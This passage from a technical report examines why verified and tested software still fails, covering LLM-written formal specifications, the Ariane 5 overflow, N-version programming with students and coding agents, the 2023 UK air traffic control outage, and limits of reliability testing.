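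Proof-writing ability varies greatly with the task and the model. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of its competition problems, but correct specifications for only 57.16% and proofs for 13.82%. The proof figure is a poor guide to current systems, because by September Anthropic had produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Better proofs do not fix wrong specifications, though. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that more capable models wrote more specifications that the verification tool accepted, but that how well these matched the requirements did not improve proportionally.

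People also miss gaps in specifications. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions in their benchmark's expert-reviewed specifications by testing the specifications against deliberately wrong outputs. One specification, for a program that returns positions in a list, accepted −9 and −8.

Agarwal and colleagues also test specifications by running them on examples, many of them from a programming-contest site where competitors try to break each other's solutions. The best model they tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of 581 problems. Asking a model to judge specifications was less reliable than testing them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49.

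Amster and colleagues use two models to check whether a formal specification matches the original request. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, which makes it less likely to describe what was requested instead of what was specified. The second compares the translation with the request. On specifications written in Dafny, this method scored 93.1%, the average of its success rates at accepting good specifications and rejecting bad ones. A single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when given a list of mistakes to look for and harmless differences to ignore. With the strongest judge tested, the two-model method had almost no advantage over a single model given the list. Dafny's own verifier caught none of the 182 defective examples.

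None of these checks is complete, but they fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. A developer could read the English translation, try the specification on known right and wrong outputs, and then deliberately break the program to see whether the proof still succeeds.

### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

IronFleet's developers had anticipated duplicate requests and written code to discard them, but their specification omitted the rule, so the bug was a specification failure. Chapar's developers had not provided for duplicate packets, and their proof relied on a false assumption about the network. That bug was both a specification failure and a distributional one, as was lean-zip's crash on an impossible file size.

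CompCert's mistranslated comparison was a distributional failure. The C standard defines the correct result for that expression, but apparently nobody had tested the unproved front end with it. The incomplete specifications in the AI studies are specification failures wherever the original request described the missing behaviour, because the model left out something already known.

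## Ariane 5 and old software on a new flight path

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after ignition because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space reserved for it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large number. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the cost at about $370 million and the delay at a year.

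The European and French space agencies set up the independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), rests on much better evidence than investigators had for Mars Polar Lander. The Board had telemetry and the memory contents of both guidance units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad. A simulation using the flight's actual trajectory then reproduced the failure.

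### An overflow in flight

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Each had its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer. The main computer steered the engine nozzles using data from one unit, and the other ran the same software on identical hardware as a backup.

The software included an alignment function, which works out before launch which way is down and which way is north. On this flight it was still running after lift-off. It calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which has an enormous range, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

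About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large to convert:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit and raised an exception, a signal that interrupts a program when something goes wrong. The unit's computer shut down.
2. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. (Le Lann gives 72 milliseconds as the gap between the two shutdowns, but it is the length of the cycle.)
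3. The active unit sent out diagnostic information, which the main computer used as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off the boosters. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

In simplified form, the relevant software did this:

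```
while the alignment function is running:
    bias = calculate_horizontal_bias()       # 64-bit floating point
    stored_bias = to_16_bit_integer(bias)    # fails above 32,767

on any exception:
    report the failure to the main computer
    save the details in memory
    stop the processor
```

The Board considered the last line the fatal one. Nothing in flight depended on the horizontal bias, so the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. But a stopped processor could not restart, because the orientation is too difficult to recalculate mid-flight.

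### Why the alignment function was still running

The function ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. If controllers halted the countdown just after that, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. The designers therefore kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to regain control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

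Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that the software would stay the same on both rockets. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. The function's results were meaningless in flight because it was designed for a stationary rocket and counted any real movement as sensor error.

The function did no harm on Ariane 4, because the horizontal bias stayed well below the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 5, as the Inquiry Board found, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. To see how this could use up a comfortable margin, suppose that the bias had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to velocity. It would then have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5. (These figures are invented, as the Board's public report does not give the real ones.)

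### Seven variables at risk and four protected

The software's designers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might fail to convert. They protected four of them. Checks take processor time, and the designers had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they left the other three unprotected. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

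The horizontal bias was one of the three unprotected variables. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning for leaving them unprotected. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, but the source code did not justify the choice. The assumption behind it was buried in a large body of documents, where outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

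The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial units, so the supplier's tests did not include it. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously against environmental conditions, some harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested a unit under Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. Engineers could have done this on the ground by placing the unit on a turntable and feeding it artificial accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

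Engineers had another chance to catch the overflow in closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, in which the main computer's commands alter the simulated flight and so alter the next sensor readings. These simulations used much of the real equipment but replaced both inertial units with software stand-ins. A stand-in written to produce the right readings would not be expected to contain the real unit's overflow. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests, or previous use on Ariane 4, had shown that the units would work.

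The rule about stopping the processor came from a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a component breaks in one unit, shutting that unit down and switching to the backup makes sense. The Board found that the programme treated software as correct until someone showed it to be faulty, and recommended assuming software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

### Software error or missing assumption?

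The Inquiry Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system." Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought the Board had blamed the wrong profession. In Le Lann's view, the causes were mistakes in capturing the requirements and environment assumptions for Ariane 5, and in designing and sizing its computing system as a whole.

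Le Lann argues that if engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit limit, the rocket would still have crashed, and people would have called it a hardware error. The size of the horizontal bias depends on the rocket's speed, which a programmer cannot be expected to guess. Someone responsible for the whole system should have supplied the range of possible values.

This is a good argument about the conversion. In the terms used earlier, the environment assumption E was that the horizontal bias would stay below the limit, and E was false for Ariane 5. Blaming the programmers alone would also be unfair, because partners at several levels had approved the decision. But Le Lann also claims that the flight would have failed even if every module had been proven correct against its specification. That depends on what the proof covered. The software did stop the processor after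 an exception, as specified, and a proof of that would have succeeded. A proof that no exception could occur would have required a precondition limiting the horizontal bias, much like the limit on the zoo turnstile's coin counter, so the engineers would have had to write down the assumption.

The disagreement is partly about words. Le Lann calls the unit's specification incomplete, not erroneous, but in this report a specification that lacks a necessary rule counts as wrong. Le Lann's practical advice is also closer to the Board's than the argument suggests, since the Board recommended adding trajectory data to specifications and test requirements. Le Lann went further and wanted engineers to list every quantity that the software shares with the outside world, state its range, and prove that the design can handle that range. Le Lann's own group had developed a method of this kind, so Le Lann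 had an interest in recommending it. Such a list would have prompted someone to ask about horizontal velocity, but it would not have guaranteed the right answer, because engineers who believed that the old analysis still held might have entered Ariane 4's range.

### Would a contract in the code have helped?

In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) gave a third diagnosis, a "reuse specification error". Under design by contract, programmers write each routine's preconditions and postconditions into the code, and the computer can check them while the program runs. Meyer created the programming language Eiffel around this idea.

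Jézéquel and Meyer defend most of what the engineers did. The overflow analysis was right for Ariane 4, and it is reasonable not to check for something that cannot happen. What they found unacceptable was reusing a module whose code did not state its limit. They proposed a precondition along these lines:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
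```

They thought a contract would probably have prevented the crash. Its check might have failed during testing or caught the problem in flight, or reviewers might have compared the stated limit with the new rocket's behaviour. They emphasised review most, and doubted that engineers would have left the checks on in flight, because processor time was limited.

*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) disputes this at length. Garlington wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin and had worked on projects with inertial reference systems. The proposed precondition was faulty because it applied to a value that was already an integer, but the failure occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number into one. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they show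 that a contract is as easy to get wrong as the code it describes.

Garlington's more serious objections concern how the project worked. Engineers simulated Ariane 5's flight without the real units and tested the real units without its trajectory, so no test would have violated the contract. If the contract had been checked in flight, a violation would have raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to stop after any exception. The supplier's reviewers would have seen the limit but not the trajectory, because the partners had left it out. Reviewers at the prime contractor could have looked up the trajectory, but their company had agreed to omit it.

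Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language the units' software was written in, also found the case for Eiffel unconvincing, since almost any extra care at this point would have avoided the crash. Jézéquel narrowed the claim in his reply to Garlington, saying that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that engineers did need to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

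That more modest claim is well supported. The Board noted that the specification did not mention operating restrictions that came from how the unit was built. It thought such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device and would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The declaration could be in any language, including plain English, but it would need to describe the limit in terms a flight engineer could use. "Horizontal bias must not exceed 32,767" means little to someone who knows the rocket's speed in metres per second. A maximum horizontal velocity for the first 40 seconds of flight would have been much easier to compare with the trajectory.

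Garlington's preferred remedy, an integrated test with the real software and the real flight path, has stronger evidence behind it than contracts do. Investigators ran such a simulation after the accident and reproduced the failure, whereas the case for contracts depends on guessing what reviewers would have done.

ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced changes to address several of the steps that led to the failure. Engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down their processors when they detected a fault, and run real trajectories through the units' electronics. The first change alone would have saved this flight. Keeping the processors running offers some protection against undiscovered software errors, but it is hard to decide how a program should respond to an unexpected error, as Cloudflare's 2025 outage also showed.

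### Why the identical backup failed

Backups work well against random hardware faults. If each of two units has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in a million.

This calculation does not apply to a design fault. Two copies of a program that receive the same input perform the same steps, so if one fails, the other fails too. The probability of losing both units to the overflow was the same as the probability of losing one. Adding more copies would not have changed it, and a majority vote would not have helped because identical copies would all have given the same wrong result. The UK's air traffic control system had the same weakness in 2023, when its backup failed on the same flight plan as the main system.

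Le Lann criticises the Board for describing the rocket's redundancy as "considerable" when it consisted of one identical spare. The designers had wrongly assumed that at most one unit would fail and that a failed unit would stop transmitting. Stopping would not have saved the rocket, since no working unit was left to take over. But Le Lann argues that a failed unit that sends diagnostics where the main computer expects flight data could cause trouble on a later flight. Le Lann recommends backups that differ from one another for systems whose design has not been proved correct.

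### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

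Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published a full account in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Much of the program's work is geometry, such as deciding whether a set of points fits inside a given circle. An earlier experiment had revealed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected.

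Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

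Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities often failed together, so shared teaching does not explain the result.

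Some of the faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its results. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of these shared faults.

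Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper is fairly cautious. It covers one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, mostly written by people with less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. It concludes that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but does not claim that voting is useless.

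### Why independent programmers fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. It is close to 0 for an easy input and 0.5 for an input that half of all programmers would get wrong.

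Suppose that two programs come from this population at random. For a particular input x, each has a probability θ(x) of failing. Since the programmers worked separately, the probability that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = \bar{\theta}^{\,2} + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Here P(x) is again the probability of input x, and θ̄ is the average of θ(x), which is also the probability that a single program fails. The second step holds because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.

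If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be θ̄². The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some of these inputs are harder than others.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand (0.01 × 0.1). If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1% of the hard inputs (0.1 × 0.1), which is one input in ten thousand overall, or 100 times the predicted rate.

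Separate versions are still worth having in the same example. A single program fails on one input in a thousand, while two programs fail together on one in ten thousand. The pair is therefore ten times more reliable, provided that the system can tell which output is right when they disagree. With three programs and a majority vote, at least two fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs, or about 2.8 inputs in ten thousand overall. That is between three and four times better than one program, but it would be more than 300 times better if the programs failed independently.

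Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs fails on it about 65% of the time. If the specification is wrong about an input, every program that follows it fails, so extra versions do not help.

Using different methods may help more than adding teams that use the same one. For two programs from different populations, the covariance between the two difficulty functions replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance may be small or even negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Testing can reduce this diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions' remaining failures more alike.

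A separately written backup might have saved Ariane 5, since another team might have protected the horizontal bias or stored it in a larger format, and one working unit would have been enough. But that team would have received the same specification, which omitted the rocket's trajectory and required the processor to stop after an error, and it might have accepted the same argument about the safety margin.

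### Programs written by AI systems

N-version programming has always faced a major obstacle, which is that few projects can afford to write their software three times. AI systems have made extra versions cheap, so researchers are again studying whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1984 experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million random ones.

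| | Students (1984) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Most of the AI programs passed all of these tests, but those that failed tended to fail on the same ones. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points are almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agent systems. Programs from one Gemini model also failed on a borderline comparison of angles, a mistake similar to the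 students' cosine error.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs failed 387 times on average and groups failed 131 times, while 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. The other 47 programs average only about 173 failures each. Voting removed the unusual faults but not the common one, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. In each of the three languages, there were 419 tests on which two or more programs failed.

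*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. A program, or a group of programs, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped much more than varying the programming language or the wording of the request.

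The comparison with independence assumes that all tests are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that this is almost never true. To reduce this problem, Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, but some ordinary tests are still harder than others. Programmers working separately would therefore also fall short of independence, so the shortfall is not evidence that the models copy one another. It does show how much protection a developer can expect from voting. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are likely to be on hard inputs, where other models fail too.

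### Was the input anticipated, and was the specification right?

The engineers had considered whether the horizontal bias could overflow and had decided that it could not. That was true for every Ariane 4 flight, so the same conversion was harmless on that rocket. They had anticipated this type of failure but not the values that Ariane 5 would produce, even though the project could have calculated them from the planned trajectory. The specification omitted that trajectory, and its rule for exceptions was wrong for a fault that both units shared. The loss was therefore both a distributional failure and a specification failure.

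## The UK air traffic control failure of 2023 and a rare flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the UK's automatic flight-plan processing for almost six hours, because the software confused a waypoint in France with one of the same name in North Dakota. The software belonged to NATS, which runs air traffic control for flights over the UK. Unlike Ariane 5's guidance software, which failed on its first flight aboard a new rocket, NATS's software had been doing the same job since 2018 and had handled about 15 million plans without a comparable failure. The case therefore raises the question of how much a long record of success can prove.

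### How the software found the UK part of a route

An airline that wants to fly through European airspace files a plan with Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. The filed route lists waypoints (named positions) and airways (named routes between them). Eurocontrol adds a much longer list that includes the waypoints along each airway, and sends both lists to the countries on the route. NATS's program, FPRSA-R, must then find the part of the filed route that crosses UK airspace and translate it for the older system that supplies controllers' screens.

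The final report on the incident by NATS describes the search, which in simplified form works like this:

```
entry = waypoint where the flight enters UK airspace
exit  = waypoint where the flight leaves UK airspace

start = find entry in the filed route, searching from the beginning
for each waypoint in the long list, from exit onwards:
    end = find that waypoint in the filed route, searching from the end
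    if found: leave the loop

UK part = filed route from start to end
```

The loop is necessary because a filed route does not have to name the exit point. If the exit point is missing, the program looks for the next waypoint after it, then the one after that, and accepts a UK section of the route that runs slightly past the border.

The plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The aircraft would enter UK airspace at a waypoint called APSOV and leave at SITET. The program found APSOV in the filed route but not SITET, because the airline had described the Channel crossing by the name of an airway. It then searched for the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was missing for the same reason, and then for DVL, the code for Deauville in Normandy. Deauville was missing too, but the filed route contained a different DVL, for Devils Lake in North Dakota, which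 the aircraft would pass almost six hours before it reached the UK. The program used Devils Lake as the end of the UK part of the route, which placed the end before the start. It could not extract a route from this and raised a critical exception.

NATS lists six attributes that a plan needed to have to cause this failure:

| Attribute | On 28 August |
|---|---|
| Two waypoints on the route share a name | DVL appeared twice |
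| Both are outside the UK, one before it and one after | North Dakota and Normandy |
| One is close to the UK exit point | Deauville was the second waypoint after the exit |
| The filed route names the earlier one | It named Devils Lake |
| The filed route omits the later one | It omitted Deauville |
| The filed route omits the exit point | It omitted SITET |

The fifth attribute matters because the program searches from the end of the route. If the airline had named Deauville, the program would have reached it before Devils Lake and extracted a sensible route. NATS calls the six attributes a minimum. For example, the failure also depended on the filed route not naming ETRAT, because the search would have stopped there.

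Repeated names are a familiar problem in aviation. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the report of an independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS. International standards require waypoints with the same code to be far apart, and the two DVLs are separated by about 4,000 nautical miles. The distance helps to prevent confusion locally, but a long-haul flight can pass both.

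### Twenty seconds to stop and six hours to restart

The designers had programmed FPRSA-R to shut down after a critical exception, so that controllers would not receive wrong data. When the main system shut down, the backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, within about 20 seconds. Like Ariane 5's second guidance unit, the backup failed because it ran the same software as the main system. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the CAA panel that the backup was mainly there in case of hardware failures. It agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main system.

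The system's log entry recorded that it had gone into maintenance mode but did not identify the plan responsible. Engineers restarted the software at 08:59, 27 minutes after the failure, and it stopped again. The message switch that feeds FPRSA-R keeps each plan in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan, so the switch sent the same plan again every time the two systems reconnected. The engineers had created a separate queue to hold back new plans, but they did not know that the original plan was still pending.

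A specialist engineer, on call at home for the bank holiday, reached the control centre at 11:47 and tried restarting the hardware, without success. NATS contacted Frequentis Comsoft at 12:39. Its engineers saw in more detailed logs that one message was arriving repeatedly, and within about 20 minutes they showed NATS how to isolate it. Nobody yet knew what was wrong with the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

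In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS also had four hours of processed plans in storage, but these became less accurate as airlines changed their flights. NATS began restricting traffic at 11:00 and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. Neither investigation found that the failure had compromised safety. The CAA estimates that the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

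NATS defended the decision to stop the whole system. It told the panel that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that the error had prevented the software from completing the checks needed to pass the plan to staff. The panel still thought the design should have included a better safeguard, such as setting the plan aside.

Later evidence supports the panel. In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 software, which sent it for manual processing and continued with the others. NATS had told the panel that this was not possible, but the original software could do it, at least for this kind of error, because it contained a check that identified an exit before the entry as invalid. In 2021, Frequentis Comsoft rewrote this part of the program to accommodate a change to the airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland,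 and the new version did not include the check, which NATS had not known existed.

### A rule that was in the guide but not in the code

The 2018 version could handle the plan, but it had the same underlying fault as the later version and could look for the exit point in a part of the route before the entry point. NATS had written the manufacturer a step-by-step guide to extracting the UK part of a route, and it covered this condition. The formal requirement was much shorter, specifying only that the system must calculate the UK route from the entry and exit points. NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a separate requirement.

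Frequentis Comsoft accepts that it used the guide to write its detailed requirements and that the guide covered the condition. It told the panel that the coding was more complex than expected and its programmers had missed this logic.

The tests did not reveal the omission. NATS focused on whether the final output was right, using historic and simulated plans. It ran more than 400,000 test plans before accepting the 2021 version. Some had other kinds of repeated waypoint, but none had all six attributes. NATS concluded that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict. But NATS had identified the condition and passed it to the manufacturer, so the panel expected the manufacturer to have tested the code for it and NATS to have confirmed that it worked.

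The panel has the better argument, because nobody needed to predict the combination. The missing rule was that the program must ignore any match that comes before the entry point. An engineer testing this rule would make up a route whose only match comes before the entry point. Such a route needs a repeated name and must omit both the exit point and the later waypoint with that name, so it would have all six attributes without anyone listing them. The requirements tracing described for Mars Polar Lander could have prompted this test if engineers had traced each step in the guide as well as the formal requirement.

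The loss of the 2018 check is a different problem. NATS had no requirement for the check and therefore no test for it, so a programmer rewriting the code could remove it and still pass every acceptance test. The simplest protection would have been a written requirement that the UK part of a route must end after it begins, and that staff must receive any plan that breaks this rule.

### What 15 million successful plans show

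Before the failure, NATS could point to 15 million plans in five years without losing both systems. To see what such a record shows, suppose that every plan has the same small probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability that n plans in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

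By the rule of three, after n successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. NATS had processed 15 million plans in five years without a failure, so its bound was 3/15,000,000, or 2 in 10 million per plan. At 3 million plans a year, that record could not rule out 0.6 failures a year, or a national outage about every 20 months.

The true rate may be far below this bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another way to interpret the same kind of record. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

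$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After five years without a failure, the chance of another five without one is therefore one half, and the chance of a failure in the next year is one in six. Someone with other good evidence, such as a proof or a careful review of the code, could reasonably be more confident in the software.

The 2021 rewrite makes the record even weaker evidence, because plans processed before it provide little evidence about faults in the new code. NATS argues that the figure of 15 million still applies because the earlier versions never received a plan like this one either, which is reasonable as a measure of how rare the plan was. Even if the new version had started work on 1 January 2021, it would have processed only about 8 million plans by the day of the failure, at the average rate. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.1 failures a year, almost twice the limit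 based on 15 million plans.

All these calculations assume that future plans will resemble past ones, but airlines open new routes and authorities redesign airspace. The French Bee flight had operated before on nominally the same route, but its exact track varied from day to day and had never combined these waypoints. Airlines also fly the same routes every day, so many of the 15 million plans must have been near-copies, and the record covers less variety than its size suggests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers have no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

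### Testing according to use

If reliability depends on the pattern of use, testers can copy that pattern. This is the idea behind operational-profile testing, which the software engineer John Musa developed. Musa (1999) builds the profile from a system's functions, not its individual inputs, as in this example for Fone Follower, a telephone system that forwards calls:

| Operation | Probability |
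|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| All other operations | 0.50 |

A team with 1,000 tests would use about 180 on the first operation, 170 on the second and 150 on the third, choosing inputs at random within each operation. Testers then tend to find the faults that would cause the most failures in use before the others, and they can use the failure rate in testing to estimate the rate users will experience.

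The method becomes less efficient as a program improves, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a military-style command and control system in which engineers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures, it was 1,054. Between those points, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, while reliability improved less than fourfold.

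Rare inputs are also unlikely to appear in the tests. Assuming a plan like French Bee's turns up once in 15 million, NATS would have had less than a 3% chance of including one if it had drawn its 400,000 test plans at random from real traffic.

Testers can compensate by running extra tests on rare but dangerous operations. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial based on Musa's course, recommends allocating tests by both frequency of use and criticality. Testers must then correct for the extra tests before estimating reliability. They also have to know which operations need the extra tests. A profile for FPRSA-R might well have listed flights that cross the UK without landing, but it would have needed much finer categories to single out those that pass two waypoints with the same name.

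### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need to be far more reliable than flight-plan processing. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

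A billion hours is about 114,000 years. If a machine has run for that long without failing, and there is no other evidence of its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an even chance of running for as long again without failing. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires three times as much failure-free testing, or 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also conclude that such testing is infeasible, using a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that testing until one failure could be expected would take more than a million years on one machine, or about 114,000 years on ten.

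Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could stop testing earlier and extrapolate from how quickly fixes were improving the program. They fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which testers removed faults one by one. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

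These figures apply to software that handles many inputs a second and that engineers can test only at normal speed. Butler and Finelli show that testing takes much less time for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 months.

Flight-plan processing is closer to this second kind of system. After the repair, FPRSA-R worked through four hours of plans in about nine minutes, 27 times faster than they normally arrive. To be 95% confident that the software would fail less than once a century, NATS would need it to process 900 million plans without failing, which is 300 years of traffic. At the speed FPRSA-R reached after the repair, 100 machines could process that many in about six weeks.

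The harder problem is finding 900 million realistic plans. NATS had only five years' worth, so it would have to generate the rest, and a generator whose programmers had not thought about repeated waypoints might never produce the fatal combination. NATS would also need an automatic way to decide whether each output was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue more generally that faster computers have made very long tests possible, so the main doubts now concern whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results can be trusted.

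They also deny that their work set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence is available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For NATS, testing could have supported a useful claim about ordinary traffic, but not about combinations of waypoints that the test plans did not contain.

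### Testing combinations on purpose

Combinatorial testing takes the opposite approach to an operational profile. Testers ignore how often each situation occurs and make sure that their tests include every combination of a few factors. In the simplest version, pairwise testing, every pair of values must appear together at least once. For example, three yes-or-no factors have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

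| Test | Repeated waypoint name? | Exit point missing? | Departure outside Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

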